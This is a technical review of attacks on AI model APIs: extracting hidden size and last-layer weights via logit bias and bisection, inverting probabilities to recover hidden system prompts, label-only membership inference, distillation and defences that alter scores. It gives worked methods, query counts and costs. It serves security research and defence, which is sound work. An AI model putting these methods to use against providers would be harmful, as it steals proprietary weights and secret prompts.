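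For example, a toy model could have four tokens, a hidden vector of two numbers, and a W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 3 |
| C | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |

An attacker sees only the last column. The logits for C are twice those for B minus those for A, and the logits for any further prompt will also be some combination of A's and B's, so the hidden size must be 2.

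With a real model, the attacker collects logit vectors until new ones add no new information. Because of rounding errors, no vector is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore calculates the vectors' singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Of six open models, only GPT-2 Small had an estimate clearly different from its hidden size, 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

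The same replies reveal W up to a linear transformation. The logits for A and B, placed side by side, form a matrix with the rows (1, 2), (1, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 3), which is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. More queries can't remove this ambiguity, because a model with a transformed W and earlier layers that compensate for it would give exactly the same logits.

This attack starts from the last layer, whereas cryptanalytic extraction starts from the first and needs inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with tokens.

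### Undoing the top-k limit

To get all the logits from an interface that returns only the top five logprobs, Carlini and colleagues used logit bias. Let R be the most likely token, with logit z_R, and let i be a token too unlikely to appear in the reply. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which lifts it into the top five. The two logprobs are then

logprob of i = z_i + B − S

logprob of R = z_R − S

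where S is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. The attacker doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting removes it:

z_i − z_R = (logprob of i) − B − (logprob of R)

For example, after "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might have a logit of 6 and "cheese" a logit of −2. A bias of 10 raises the logit of "cheese" to 8. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the service returns log probabilities of −0.127 for "cheese" and −2.127 for "Paris". Subtracting the "Paris" value and the bias from the "cheese" value gives −0.127 + 2.127 − 10 = −8, the difference between the original logits.

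With k = 5, each query covers four biased tokens plus the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the hidden size takes fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needs only slightly more tokens than the hidden vector has entries. It also takes about that many prompts, so a hidden size of 2,048 requires roughly 2,050 × 2,050 / 4 queries, or just over a million. Recovering W takes all 25,000 queries for every prompt.

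OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five models that were on sale in January 2024:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

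OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage, with typical errors per weight of 0.0005 and 0.0007.

They also tested tighter interfaces, including one that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only a bias of −1. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 1 shifts some of its probability to the other tokens. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the attacker lowers a token with a probability of 0.1, the top token rises to about 0.534. The attacker can use that rise to calculate the lowered token's original probability. The method is imprecise for rare tokens, because lowering a one-in-a-million token barely changes the top token's probability.

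Without any logprobs, the attacker can still use bisection to find the gap between two tokens' logits. At temperature 0, the service always picks the most likely token, so "cheese" replaces "Paris" as soon as the bias on "cheese" exceeds the gap of 8. Ten queries narrow a range of 0 to 100 down to about 0.1. Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient, because each query then compares the winning token with all the others.

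| Reply | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Token only | Bisection, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Token only | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing the logprobs but keeping the bias thus raised the number of queries about 15-fold and cost a few bits of precision.

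### The providers' response and a second team's findings

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it. OpenAI then stopped logit bias from influencing the top logprobs it returned, which blocks the reference-token method. Google also changed its interface. Bisection still works wherever a client can set biases and see the chosen token, but it takes more queries.

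Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same structure. They point out that the largest part of the work, mapping which logit vectors a model can produce, has to be done only once. After that, a few thousand logits determine the rest of any new vector, just as the first two logits determine the other two in the toy model. With top-five logprobs, this reduces the queries needed for a new prompt from 25,000 to about 800. The map can also be shared, so Finlayson and colleagues consider hiding logprobs an insufficient defence. Removing logit bias would work, since they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but clients would lose a useful tool.

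"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" reports an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo that cost less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but the paper guesses that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted replies would have inflated the count. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536 isn't a power of two. The paper also suggests that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters per token, which is even less certain because it rests on the typical proportions of other models.

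Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of one layer and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak is useful because it lets customers check what a provider is selling them. If a model's logits change but still fit the old map, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they no longer fit, the last layer has changed too. A customer could also detect a company reselling an open model under another name.

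### Recovering a hidden prompt

Companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model often put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text and try to keep them secret. But the model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text, including the system prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and found that the probabilities still differed many words later. Much of the difference was in tokens the model would almost never produce.

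Morris and colleagues then trained a second language model, an inverter, to turn a single vector of 32,000 next-token probabilities back into the prompt. They used 2.33 million prompts and held some back for testing. The inverter recovered 27% of the held-out prompts word for word from Llama 2 7B and 23% from its chat version. Many of its other attempts were close. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published "Of Mice and Men", and the inverter turned it into a question about J.D. Salinger, "The Catcher in the Rye" and the Pulitzer Prize.

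An inverter trained on a sample of the chat model's text recovered no prompt exactly. When Morris and colleagues kept only the k highest probabilities, the reconstructions were also poor until k covered almost the whole vocabulary. They seem to have used the inverter trained on full vectors here, so an attacker who trained one on top-k replies might do better.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improves the attack by using the probabilities from many steps of the reply. A model may not return to some part of the prompt until later in the reply, so later probabilities can reveal words that the first vector doesn't. Because of the structure of the model's last layer, slightly more logprobs than the hidden size contain the same information as the full vector, so the attacker doesn't need to store a full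 vector for each step, which would be impractical. For GPT-3.5, the paper estimates that about 4,600 logprobs per step would be enough, instead of all 100,277.

The next table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The text-only method, output-to-prompt, normally uses about 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. The inverters had trained on prompts like those in the first column of results, but not on the other two collections.

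| What the attacker sees | Mixed instructions | Programming tasks | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| All probabilities for one token | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| All probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% | 60% | 13% |

Text alone did about as well as the probabilities for a single token, so the first text inverter failed more because of its own limitations than because text contains too little information. Probabilities over many steps worked clearly better than either. This advantage disappeared when the attacker moved to a different model without retraining. On Mistral 7B, the text-only method recovered more of each prompt than the multi-step method did.

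System prompts were much harder to recover than user prompts. Word-level overlap with the original (token F1, where 100 is a perfect match) was 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 on the mixed instructions. Nazir and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models less likely to reveal system prompts. Prompts were far easier to recover from the version of Llama 2 without chat training. The best handwritten request to repeat the earlier text recovered 65% of the conversation prompts exactly, while the attack using probabilities recovered 35%.

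Text-only methods have since improved. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one reply. It uses text generated by the target to train a model that writes backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it. Against Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, its token F1 was 64, compared with 21 for output-to-prompt. The paper also reports an "exact match" score of 65%, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because each of those would have an F1 of 100 and the average would then be at least 65. Against the larger Llama 2 7B, the F1 was only 12.

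Two other papers from 2025 assume that the attacker has the model's weights, not only the provider's replies. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* works from text, and its assumption is realistic for companies such as DeepSeek that publish their weights. *GPT, But Backwards* includes a review of earlier work, which also reports that logits give higher recovery rates than text.

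Returning text without probabilities and setting the temperature to 0 does not fully protect prompts, although Morris and colleagues concluded that this was the only foolproof protection. They also showed that a client who can set logit biases can still find the probabilities by bisection at temperature 0. The newer text-only attacks recover some prompts without any probabilities.

### What OpenAI and Google return in late 2026

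OpenAI's flagship models no longer return logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither logprobs nor custom values for temperature and top_p, which control how randomly the service picks tokens. OpenAI gives no reason there. The entries for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol don't mention logprobs. In the reference for its chat interface, OpenAI warns that the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

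In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Users found that newer GPT-5 models did return some logprobs with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned them for up to five candidates per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob, but requests for two or more candidates caused a server error. One user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, so the error was probably a bug rather than a deliberate limit.

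A user who tried the settings of OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that the model accepted logit bias and temperature but not logprobs. Bisection needs only those two settings, although the user didn't test whether an attack would work.

Google's newer models don't return logprobs either. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. J_Kvt was told that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but not why or whether they would come back. Access can also depend on the interface used to reach a model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin requested logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates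 OpenAI's, and the service rejected the setting as unknown.

OpenAI's response to the attacks of 2024 was narrower than these limits and kept logprobs for ordinary models, so the limits may not be a late reaction to those attacks. Hidden reasoning may be a better explanation, though not an official one, since a provider that hides this text to prevent copying has little reason to publish its probabilities. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* notes that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview, and guesses that the company dropped them because it was already running a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens.

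Honest users lose an easy measure of confidence. The developer who started that thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's answers based on retrieved documents, and had to give this up when moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. Logprobs are also useful in speech recognition. In its reference for OpenAI's transcription models, Microsoft describes them as a way to understand the model's confidence in the transcription. Software can therefore use them to flag doubtful words for a person to check. The listed models include gpt-4o-transcribe, which OpenAI will shut down in February 2027. Customers also lose the method that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for checking whether a model has changed without announcement.

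Logprobs would probably be a poorer measure of confidence for a reasoning model than for other models. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer in its hidden text before writing it out, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 1 even if another run would have reached a different conclusion. Asking the same question several times and counting the answers avoids this problem but is expensive. If a model gives a certain answer 80% of the time, estimating that share from 100 runs gives a standard error of 4 percentage points and costs 100 times as much as a single reply.

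## Language models that return only text

A language model that returns only text resembles a classifier that returns only labels, because its reply shows which tokens were chosen but not how probable they were. But a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens rather than a single label. Language model services also usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, whereas a classifier gives the same label every time. An attacker can therefore estimate the missing probabilities by repeating a query and counting the replies. Some attempts to make chat models break their rules use token probabilities, and others do not.

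### Counting repeated replies

Suppose a model gives the token "blue" a probability of 0.3 after "The old door was". An attacker who sends this text 100 times and asks for one token each time will get "blue" about 30 times. For a true probability p and n replies, the standard error of the estimated share is

√(p·(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 · 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046

so the estimate will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.39. Attackers on classifiers can do something similar with noisy copies of an input, but they have to add the noise themselves. Here the service supplies the randomness.

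Counting works badly for rare tokens. If "mauve" has a probability of 0.001, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 replies. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true probability takes about 230 replies for "blue" and about 100,000 for "mauve". A service that reported the token's logprob would reveal the probability in one query.

The attacker also has to know how the service picks tokens. At temperature 0 every reply is the same, so counting replies shows only which token is most likely. Other settings distort the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the smaller probability to about 0.16.

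### Membership inference from single words

Like classifiers, language models tend to assign higher probabilities to their training data. An attacker with logprobs can average them over a text to calculate its perplexity, exp(−average logprob), which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the text's tokens. If the model returns only text, the attacker has to estimate the logprobs.

PETAL, which He and colleagues present in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, uses one reply per token and an open model as a guide:

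1. Run an open model, such as GPT-2 XL, on the text. At each position, record the logprob of the real next token and how similar in meaning it is to the token the model would have generated.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the logprob from the similarity.
3. Send the target model the beginning of the text, up to each position in turn, and compare the first token it generates with the real one.
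4. Use the line to turn these similarities into estimated logprobs, and calculate the perplexity. A low value points to a member.

If the text continues "We all" with "love", a model that generates "like" probably gives "love" a higher probability than a model that generates "hate". Suppose the line fitted to estimate a token's logprob from its similarity to the generated token is logprob = 4 · similarity − 4.5. Three tokens with similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 then get estimated logprobs of −0.5, −2.1 and −3.7, and the estimated perplexity is exp(2.1), or about 8.2.

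The attack sends the model the real text up to each position and uses only the first token of each reply, because later tokens depend on what the model has already written. If the text is "Donald Trump is a president" and the model continues "Donald" with "Duck", the rest of its sentence will be about a cartoon character, even if it trained on the original. The next query contains the real words "Donald Trump", so the wrong guess doesn't affect later predictions.

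He et al. also tried older label-only attacks, which test how much a model's output changes when the attacker rewords the input. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, these attacks had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. PETAL reached 0.64, the same as an attack using the true perplexity. At an FPR of 1%, PETAL identified 4.9% of members, against 6.2% for true perplexity. PETAL did worse on scientific papers, with an AUC of 0.58 against 0.66, possibly because GPT-2 XL models their typesetting code poorly.

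### Sampling every word many times

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes SimMIA, which replaces the open model with repeated sampling. For each word of the text, the attacker asks the target for the next word up to 100 times and averages the replies' similarity to the real word. Another version counts only exact matches, which directly estimates the real word's probability.

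The attacker then puts several texts that the model wasn't trained on in front of the text being tested and repeats the process. These texts tend to disturb the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. The attack divides the new average similarity at each word by the original one, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.75, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 gives 0.97. It then averages the ratios over all words, and a low average points to a member. Without this comparison, the AUC on short texts fell from 0.70 to 0.57.

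WPMIA (September 2026), which Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, propose as a more principled method, also samples the next word but converts the results into logarithms, as a true likelihood would require. Each sampled word counts as a partial match with weight

exp((cosine similarity − 1)/τ)

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls. With τ = 0.2, an exact match counts as 1, a close synonym with a similarity of 0.8 as 0.37, and an unrelated word with a similarity of 0.2 as 0.02. If ten replies contain four exact matches, three such synonyms and three unrelated words, the estimate is 0.52, compared with 0.4 from exact matches alone. The partial matches keep the estimate from dropping to zero when the real word doesn't appear, but they also inflate it, so the result isn't strictly the word's probability.

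WPMIA samples each word in three contexts: with nothing in front of the text, with known non-members in front, and with known members in front. Its score is

(L_non-member − L_member) / L_plain

where each L is the average estimated log-probability in that context. Suppose a member has averages of −2.6, −1.9 and −2.0, in the order of the formula. Its score is 0.35. A non-member with −2.9, −3.0 and −3.0 scores about −0.03. On Pythia-6.9B, the plain average alone had an AUC of 0.59 on short texts. Adding the non-member context raised it to 0.75, and the member context to 0.85.

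The next table compares these attacks with two that use the model's probabilities. The loss attack uses a text's average logprob, while ReCaLL compares the text's logprobs with and without non-members placed before it. WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia texts about events before 2017 (presumed members) and from 2023 onwards (non-members). MIMIR takes members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public collection of text. All the figures come from Niu and colleagues.

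| Attack | What it uses | WikiMIA, AUC | WikiMIA, members found at 5% FPR | MIMIR, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.65 | 14.2% | 0.74 |
| ReCaLL | Probabilities | 0.85 | 32.7% | 0.73 |
| PETAL | Text | 0.64 | 14.6% | 0.69 |
| SimMIA | Text | 0.72 | 16.0% | 0.70 |
| SimMIA, exact matches | Text | 0.79 | 24.9% | 0.61 |
| WPMIA | Text | 0.85 | 35.2% | 0.73 |

WPMIA matches ReCaLL here, but it compares against known members, which ReCaLL doesn't use. An attacker with probabilities could calculate WPMIA's score without sampling error. WPMIA fell behind when Niu and colleagues cut the number of samples per word from 100 to 10, with an AUC of 0.66 on Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, compared with 0.91 for ReCaLL.

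Yi and Li tested more directly how much probabilities help by giving SimMIA extra information about GPT-4.1 mini. The AUC was 0.853 with text alone, 0.870 when the attacker could also see how the service divided text into tokens, and 0.937 with the logprobs of the generated tokens. The gain from logprobs is probably real but hard to estimate, because SimMIA's text-only AUC on another model, GPT-5-Chat, was 0.76 in one of their tests and 0.82 in another.

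### Tests on commercial models

Both teams attacked three commercial models using WikiMIA-25, a newer collection that Yi and Li built. Its presumed members describe events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members describe events from March to September 2025. Chat models don't normally continue a text, so the attackers instructed them to return only the next word. The counts therefore depend on how a chat model follows that instruction, which may differ from how it would predict ordinary text.

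The table gives the share of members found at an FPR of 5%. Both SimMIA columns use the version of the attack that scores words by similarity.

| Model | WPMIA | SimMIA, as run by Yi and Li | SimMIA, as run by Niu and colleagues | Cost of the WPMIA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 22.1% | 51.3% | 6.2% | $241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 29.2% | 28.5% | $78 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 21.2% | 37.2% | $267 |

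WPMIA found 42.0% of members on average, but the ranking of the two attacks is uncertain. In Yi and Li's own result, SimMIA found more than twice as many members on the Claude model as WPMIA did, but in Niu and colleagues' rerun, SimMIA barely did better than guessing. The samples were small. After setting aside the texts to place in front, Niu and colleagues had 113 members and 113 non-members, so an FPR of 5% means about five non-members wrongly flagged as members. Sample size may not fully explain the difference, however, because SimMIA's AUC on the Claude model, which is calculated from all the texts, also differed widely, at 0.87 in one paper and 0.61 in the other.

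The attack on the commercial models took about 1,050 requests per text and cost between $0.35 and $1.18 each time. With access to probabilities, an attacker can get the logprobs of the whole text in one pass through the model. The attack used only 10 samples per word, and it might have done better with more. In repeated tests on Pythia-6.9B, WPMIA's average AUC on short texts was 0.68 with 10 samples and 0.84 with 100.

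### Detecting membership or detecting dates

These results are hard to interpret because the members and non-members in WikiMIA differ in ways unrelated to training. For example, a text that mentions ChatGPT can't date from 2016, which anyone can tell without querying a model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested "blind" attacks, which don't use the model at all. These attacks beat the best published membership attacks on eight published test collections.

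One of them was a classifier that only counted the words in each text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at an FPR of 5%. WPMIA found 35.2% to 40.8%, depending on the length of the texts, and needed roughly 10,000 requests even for a short one. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples of members and non-members, but its success shows that an attack can score well on WikiMIA by detecting the date of a text.

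He et al. acknowledge the problem but argue that telling members from newer non-members is useful in practice. It may be useful for finding out when a model's training data ends, but it doesn't help a newspaper find out whether a model trained on one particular article from 2015. That requires a comparison with other articles from 2015. The model may also have trained on other coverage of the same event, and so predict the article well without having trained on it.

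He and colleagues also report results on MIMIR, where members and non-members come from the same collection. But MIMIR has its own selection problem. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that includes only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-token sequences also appearing in a member. Ordinary non-members often overlap more. Duan, Suri and colleagues, who built MIMIR, found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the overlap averaged over 30% for test texts from Wikipedia and arXiv, and that attacks did better on non-members with less overlap. SimMIA's and WPMIA's MIMIR results both use seven-token filtering, so they probably overstate how well the attacks would work on typical texts.

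Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by testing Pythia models partway through training, at step 97,000 of 143,000. They used texts from before that step as members and later texts as non-members. Because developers shuffle the training data, the two groups should resemble each other. Blind attacks did no better than guessing, as they should on a fair test. Six published attacks that use more than text did no better either, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

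ReCaLL was one of the six. Its AUC was below 0.5 on every model size, compared with 0.85 on WikiMIA. SimMIA and WPMIA build on ReCaLL's idea of placing other texts in front of the one being tested, so their results may depend on dates too. When Yi and Li replaced the WikiMIA non-members in front of each text with Wikipedia non-members from MIMIR, SimMIA's AUC on short texts fell from 0.70 to 0.51. Both sets were Wikipedia texts that the model hadn't trained on, but the replacements weren't about events after 2023. The attack may therefore have been measuring whether a text resembled recent news.

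Probabilities do reveal some membership on carefully matched texts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-counting classifier had an average AUC of 0.50 on these texts. The best of 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, averaged 0.68. Detection was easiest for curated mathematics problems and much harder for the ordinary web pages, code and papers used in early training. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, which is enough to make an attack that performs at chance appear excellent.

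Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) provide the best check of text-only attacks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. Their attack gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 continuations, and measures how many word sequences they share with the real second half. They tested it on a WikiMIA-style collection and on a harder one, in which the members are old versions of Wikipedia summaries and the non-members are recent versions of the same summaries.

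| Model | Different articles, AUC | Old and new versions of the same articles, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The drop for the OpenAI models suggests that most of their apparent membership signal came from differences in topic and date. However, the new version of a summary may repeat sentences from the old one, which would make the harder test difficult even for an attack that detects real memorisation. On LLaMA-65B, the text attack did equally well in both tests, while an attack using the model's loss fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

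Neither Yi and Li nor Niu and colleagues report how well a blind attack performs on WikiMIA-25, where the two groups of texts are more than eight years apart. WPMIA's 42.0% is therefore weak evidence that someone could identify individual training texts in a commercial model.

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* tests whether a model has trained on any information about a particular person or organisation. Its attacks give the model a few clues, ask for related facts, and compare the answers. The AUC reached 0.97 for people but was lower for organisations. Names are short and appear in many documents, so differences in writing style should matter less. The paper's theory assumes that a model never produces correct facts about someone it hasn't read about, but a model could guess a person's job or nationality correctly by luck.

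### Copying a model from its text

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. To distill a text-only service, the attacker sends many prompts, saves the replies and trains the student to predict each token in them. This is extraction from labels, but the student can learn more from randomly sampled text than from a classifier's labels.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the student gives them q_yes and q_no. If the attacker had the teacher's probabilities, the student's loss would be

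−0.7 · ln(q_yes) − 0.3 · ln(q_no)

With text alone, the loss is −ln(q_yes) for the 70% of replies that say "yes" and −ln(q_no) for the 30% that say "no". Averaged over many replies, this equals the loss with full scores, so the student still moves towards 0.7 and 0.3. A label-only classifier with the same scores would return "yes" every time, and its copy would learn a probability close to 1.

Attackers who see only text get a noisier signal of the model's probabilities than those who see full scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one sampled token carries at most 16.6 bits, while a full vector contains the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens. Attackers rarely have many replies to exactly the same text, so the student model has to average over similar passages.

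Many attackers don't need the exact probabilities. Someone who wants a good programming assistant can run the programs the teacher model writes, discard those that fail and train a student model on the rest. The student won't match the teacher's probabilities, but it may still program well. A provider can withhold scores but not the text, because customers are paying for the text.

### Hidden reasoning

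The provider of a reasoning model can also withhold the model's reasoning and return only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. As with confidence masking, the customer gets the same answer but less information about how the model reached it.

A model might write 3,000 tokens of working to solve a mathematics problem and then give a 30-token answer. An attacker who gets all of this text can train a student model on each step, but one who gets only the answer has about 1% of the text, and the student would have to learn to go directly from the problem to the solution. A summary of the working might reveal the main idea but leave out the failed attempts and the checks.

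Repeated sampling can't recover the missing text. Counting the sampled answers shows how often the model reaches each one, but doesn't reveal the working behind it.

The attacker can still use the answers to check the student's own work. The student attempts each problem many times, and the attacker trains it on the attempts that end in the teacher's answer. If the student succeeds 5% of the time, this takes about 20 attempts for each usable solution, while at 0.01% it takes about 10,000. Some of these solutions will reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Hiding the working therefore hinders copying most on problems that the student can hardly ever solve. The extra computation happens on the attacker's own computers, where the provider can't see it or charge for it.

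## Defences that change or limit the reply

Customers use confidence scores, so many providers would rather make the scores less useful to attackers than stop returning them. The first widely discussed way to do this was to round the scores, as a defence against attackers who reconstruct faces.

### Rounding and reconstructed faces

In a model inversion attack on a face recognition model, someone who knows only a person's name searches for the image that gets the highest score for that name. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, did this by changing the pixels step by step in the direction that raised the score. They also proposed rounding the scores. Mansourifar and Shi (2020), in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack*, report that the 2015 results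 showed a reasonable level of rounding stopped the attack completely. Rounding hides how the attack's tiny pixel changes affect the score, as it does with ZOO.

Mansourifar and Shi assembled faces from stock parts, including 100 sets of eyes and 34 noses. The full set of parts allows about 31 billion combinations, and they searched at random for ones that got a higher score from Betaface, an online face recognition service. Swapping a nose can change the score by much more than adjusting a pixel, so the change is more likely to still show after the score is rounded. The evidence for this attack is weak. In three test cases, the reconstructed face matched the target on 12, 9 and 15 of 17 characteristics, such as baldness and gender, and an unrelated face would match on several of these by chance.

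The effect of rounding also depends on whether scores are rounded to significant figures or decimal places. *FaceLeaks* (2020) tested attacks that infer facts about the training data of face models, and found no change in their AUC when scores were rounded to one significant figure. Scores of 0.003 and 0.0004 remain distinct under that rounding, but both become zero when rounded to one decimal place.

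Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, reconstructed faces without any scores. Their attack looks for an image as far as possible from the decision boundary, on the assumption that such an image is typical of its class:

1. Train an image generator on public photographs of other people, and generate faces until the target model gives one the right name.
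2. Query the model on many variations of this face, all equally far from it in the generator's space of possible faces.
3. If some variations get another name, average their directions and move the opposite way.
4. If all of them get the right name, increase the distance and repeat.

For the toy classifier h(x) = sigmoid(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5), an attacker who starts at (1, 1) and tries points 0.5 away would get "negative" only for points towards the boundary, and so would move away from the boundary. Kahla and colleagues report that their label-only attack performed nearly as well as one that used the model's weights, and better than an earlier one that used scores. The earlier attack must therefore have made poor use of the scores.

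Altering the scores can still hinder attacks that depend on them. *Purifier* (2022) describes a defence that transforms confidence scores to prevent membership inference. When an attacker trained a network to reconstruct faces from the transformed scores, the error was four times as high as without the defence.

### Why unchanged labels limit a defence

Suppose a defence changes the scores but never the label, and take any label-only attack.

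1. The attack chooses its first query before it has seen any reply, so the defence doesn't affect this query.
2. The label that comes back is the same with and without the defence.
3. The attack chooses its second query from that label and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so this query is also the same, and so is its label. The same holds for every later query.
4. The attack therefore ends with the same result after the same number of queries.

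If a defence alters the scores but never changes the label, an attacker who ignores the scores gets the same replies as from a service that returns only labels. Such a defence therefore can't protect a model better than returning labels alone, and it may protect it less well if the altered scores still reveal something. Choquette-Choo and colleagues made this point about membership inference, but the proof applies equally to evasion, extraction and the reconstruction of faces because it doesn't depend on the attacker's goal. It assumes that the service answers every query, so it doesn't cover a provider that blocks suspicious clients.

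Such a defence can still be worthwhile if it protects a model nearly as well as returning labels alone while giving honest customers usable scores. But a test that shows it protecting the model better than a label-only service must have left out the best label-only attack.

### Testing with attacks that ignore the defence

Some defences look stronger than they are because their designers test them only with existing attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found this flaw in the evaluations of MemGuard and prediction purification, two defences that alter scores.

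They also tested adversarial regularization, in which the developer trains the classifier together with a membership attack and rewards the classifier both for accuracy and for making the attack fail. This brought an attack on the confidence scores to within 3 percentage points of guessing. Label-only attacks did much better, because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly narrowed. The defence still helped somewhat, since label-only attacks could beat the simple gap attack by at most 3 points. But making it strong enough to stop label-only attacks lowered test accuracy more than other defences did.

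Research on evasion had already encountered this problem. Some defences, such as defensive distillation, make a model's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues compare confidence masking to it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and one partially.

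### Scores that lead the attacker the wrong way

Square Attack and similar methods try to shrink the gap between the logit of the original class and the highest other logit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence, AAA, that reports a false gap. It divides the possible gaps into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each one:

reported gap = 2 · (middle of the interval) − true gap

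For a true gap between 0 and 6, the defence reflects the value around the midpoint, 3, so it reports a gap of 5 as 1 and a gap of 1 as 5. An attacker who reduces the true gap from 5 to 4 sees the reported gap rise from 1 to 2 and undoes the change. The reported gap stays positive as long as the true gap does, so the label doesn't change. Within these limits, the defence also adjusts the logits to bring the top score close to a calibrated value.

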